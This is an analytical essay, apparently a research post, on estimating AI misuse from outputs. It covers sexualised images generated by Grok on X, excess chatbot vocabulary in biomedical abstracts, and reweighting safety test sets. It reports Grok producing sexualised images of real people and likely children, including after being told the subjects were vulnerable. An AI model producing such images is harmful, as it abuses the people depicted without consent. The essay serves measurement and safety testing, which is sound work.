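The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the group's estimates for the full set, extrapolated from the sample, as 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of likely children.

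For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error is only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The figure for children is less certain, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. These margins don't include classification errors or disagreements over what "sexualised" means, which matter much more. The group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate estimate for the *New York Times* in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images and checked some of the results by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

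Part of the gap between 41% and 65% arises because the lower figure leaves out men. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 Grok images from a slightly earlier week. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those images were of women, so 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. This is close to the *Times* figure, although Bouchaud's collection was not a random sample.

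None of these figures measures misuse. The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photos, or try to establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million images may show people who asked for a picture of themselves in a bikini.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, came closer to measuring misuse by reading the requests as well. X had refused them official data access, so they used ten of their own accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27, 2026, after X had restricted the feature. They collected about two million conversations, of which 50,041 contained an image from Grok that they could still retrieve. A model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly requested. One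 researcher checked every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The figure is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only different ways of treating those 57 cases and is not a margin of error. Missing images could affect the rate more. The researchers could no longer retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of those conversations were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

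The model may also have missed cases. Fontana and colleagues think such misses are rare because the model missed fewer than 2% of the true cases in a validation sample of 200 conversations. But flagged conversations made up half of that sample and only about 5% of the full set. One miss among the 100 unflagged conversations would correspond to about 470 misses in the full set, enough to raise the rate to about 4%.

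The 3% can't be compared directly with the 65% from January, because the 3% counts requests about real people while the 65% counts anything sexualised. However, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of public images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January.

### Images that nobody posts

X's restrictions applied to Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private on Grok's app and website. AI Forensics found that this content, which included full nudity and sexual acts, was far more explicit than anything on X. Reuters reporters got sexualised images from the chatbot even after warning it that the subjects were vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them.

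Public posts therefore give the wrong mix as well as an incomplete total. A count of images on X would include many bikinis and few sexual acts, but the reverse could be true of private images. It is also unclear from the fall in January how much abuse stopped and how much moved to the app. xAI could find out by sampling its own logs, but outsiders have no sample of private images to compare with the public ones.

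### Excess words and sewage

Researchers can sometimes estimate hidden AI use from finished texts without identifying any users. Chatbots favour certain words, and dated scientific abstracts go back well before ChatGPT. If a favoured word suddenly becomes more common than its earlier trend predicts, chatbots probably account for the excess.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the ordinary word "these" as an example. From its use between 2018 and 2022, they expected it in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025. They found it in 50%. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI help, p the share of human abstracts that contain the word, and p_AI the same share for AI-assisted ones. The share of all abstracts with the word is then

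q = (1 − β)·p + β·p_AI.

Nobody knows p_AI, but it can't exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

For "these", that gives 0.17/0.67, so AI helped write at least 25% of the abstracts. The bound is low because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore look for a set of favoured words, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. That brings p_AI close to 1 and turns the lower bound into an estimate. They conclude that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI help.

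*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, an earlier study of the same kind from 2024, put AI use in that year's abstracts at 11% or more. Holzwarth and colleagues now estimate 31% for the same year. The 11% figure was correct as a lower bound, but readers could easily mistake it for an estimate.

The main weakness is the assumption that human writing would have kept to its old trend. People may pick up a chatbot's favourite words from reading them, or avoid those words so they don't sound like one. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) includes a useful check for other errors, which is to look for "excess" in abstracts from 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, so any excess that year has to be a false alarm.

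The same calculation could help with fraud, where victims can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the letters. With an archive of scam letters from before and after 2022, researchers could estimate the share written with AI. The letters would have to be scams, since AI help with an ordinary letter isn't misuse. The estimate also wouldn't cover letters missing from the archive, such as those that victims never handed over.

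*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a research report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests something similar for hacking. It puts worldwide damage from cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase caused by AI would be hard to detect within that range, so the report proposes looking for more specific signs, including AI-generated code in malware samples.

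Drug researchers use sewage in much the same way. The latest European study measured drug residues in the wastewater of 115 cities, and EUDA's *Europe's wastewater tells a new story* reports a sharp fall in MDMA and rises in ketamine and cocaine. People who would lie to an interviewer still contribute to the sample. But Drink and Drugs News' *Europe-wide surge in wastewater detections of cocaine and ketamine* points out that the method can't show how many people take a drug, how often they take it, or how pure it is.

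The number of AI images is likewise a poor guide to the number of offenders, since nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases in the study by Fontana and colleagues. Sewage testing does have one advantage over counting posts on X, because a private user's residues reach the same treatment works as everyone else's.

### From outputs to a test set

The three methods that researchers could apply to AI produce different kinds of results, and only one produces prompts that outsiders can use.

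| Method | Total | Mix of kinds | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping ban lists | Actors whom the companies could catch | Only with a separate estimate for each kind | Only in the companies' logs |
| Samples of public images | Public images | Yes, for public images | Only if the request is public too |
| Excess words | A share of the texts in an archive | Only by comparing several archives | No |

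Estimating the number of each kind of actor separately would require long lists. If the 60 shared actors in the first example were spread evenly over six kinds, each estimate would depend on ten shared actors and could easily be wrong by half.

The mix of outputs can still improve a test set whose prompts came from elsewhere. Testers weight each prompt by its kind's share of the outputs divided by that kind's share of the test set. Of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 42.2% involved a request to remove clothing or show more of the body, and the other 57.8% involved other changes, such as a costume or a pose. Suppose a test set has 900 prompts of the first kind and 100 of the second, and a model fails on 1% of the first kind and 12% of the second.

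| | Removing clothing | Other changes | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test set | 90% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Share of confirmed cases | 42.2% | 57.8% | 7.4% |
| Weight per prompt | 0.47 | 5.78 | |

The reweighted rate is more than three times the original. It is also less precise, because 100 prompts now carry most of the weight. The 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 280 equally weighted ones.

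A less obvious flaw in reweighting by outputs is that outputs record only the requests that succeeded. Bouchaud found that "bikini" was among the most prominent words in requests to Grok around the New Year. X then announced that it would block bikini edits, and in the later study only 5.2% of confirmed cases involved swimwear. Users may have lost interest, but it is at least as likely that Grok was refusing their requests.

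Testers would have to divide each kind's share of the outputs by the old model's failure rate on that kind, then rescale the results to total 100%, to recover the mix of attempts. If Grok had complied with 5% of swimwear requests and 50% of the others, swimwear would have made up about 35% of attempts. A new model without X's restrictions would face a swimwear share closer to that 35% than to the 5.2% seen in the outputs.

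Weighting the prompts in a test set can't make up for a kind of misuse that is missing from it. In 28.4% of the confirmed cases, the user asked for a specific costume, typically by supplying one picture of the person and another of the outfit. A test set made only of text prompts can't include a request that depends on two pictures. If a model fails on 7% of the other cases, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5%, if it refuses every costume request, to 33%, if it refuses none.

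Output samples are most useful for identifying kinds of misuse missing from a test set and estimating how common they are. Testers can then write prompts for those kinds, or collect prompts where the requests are public. For a scam letter, they would have only the finished text, and would have to guess whether the scammer asked for a fraudulent letter, a translation or a friendlier greeting.
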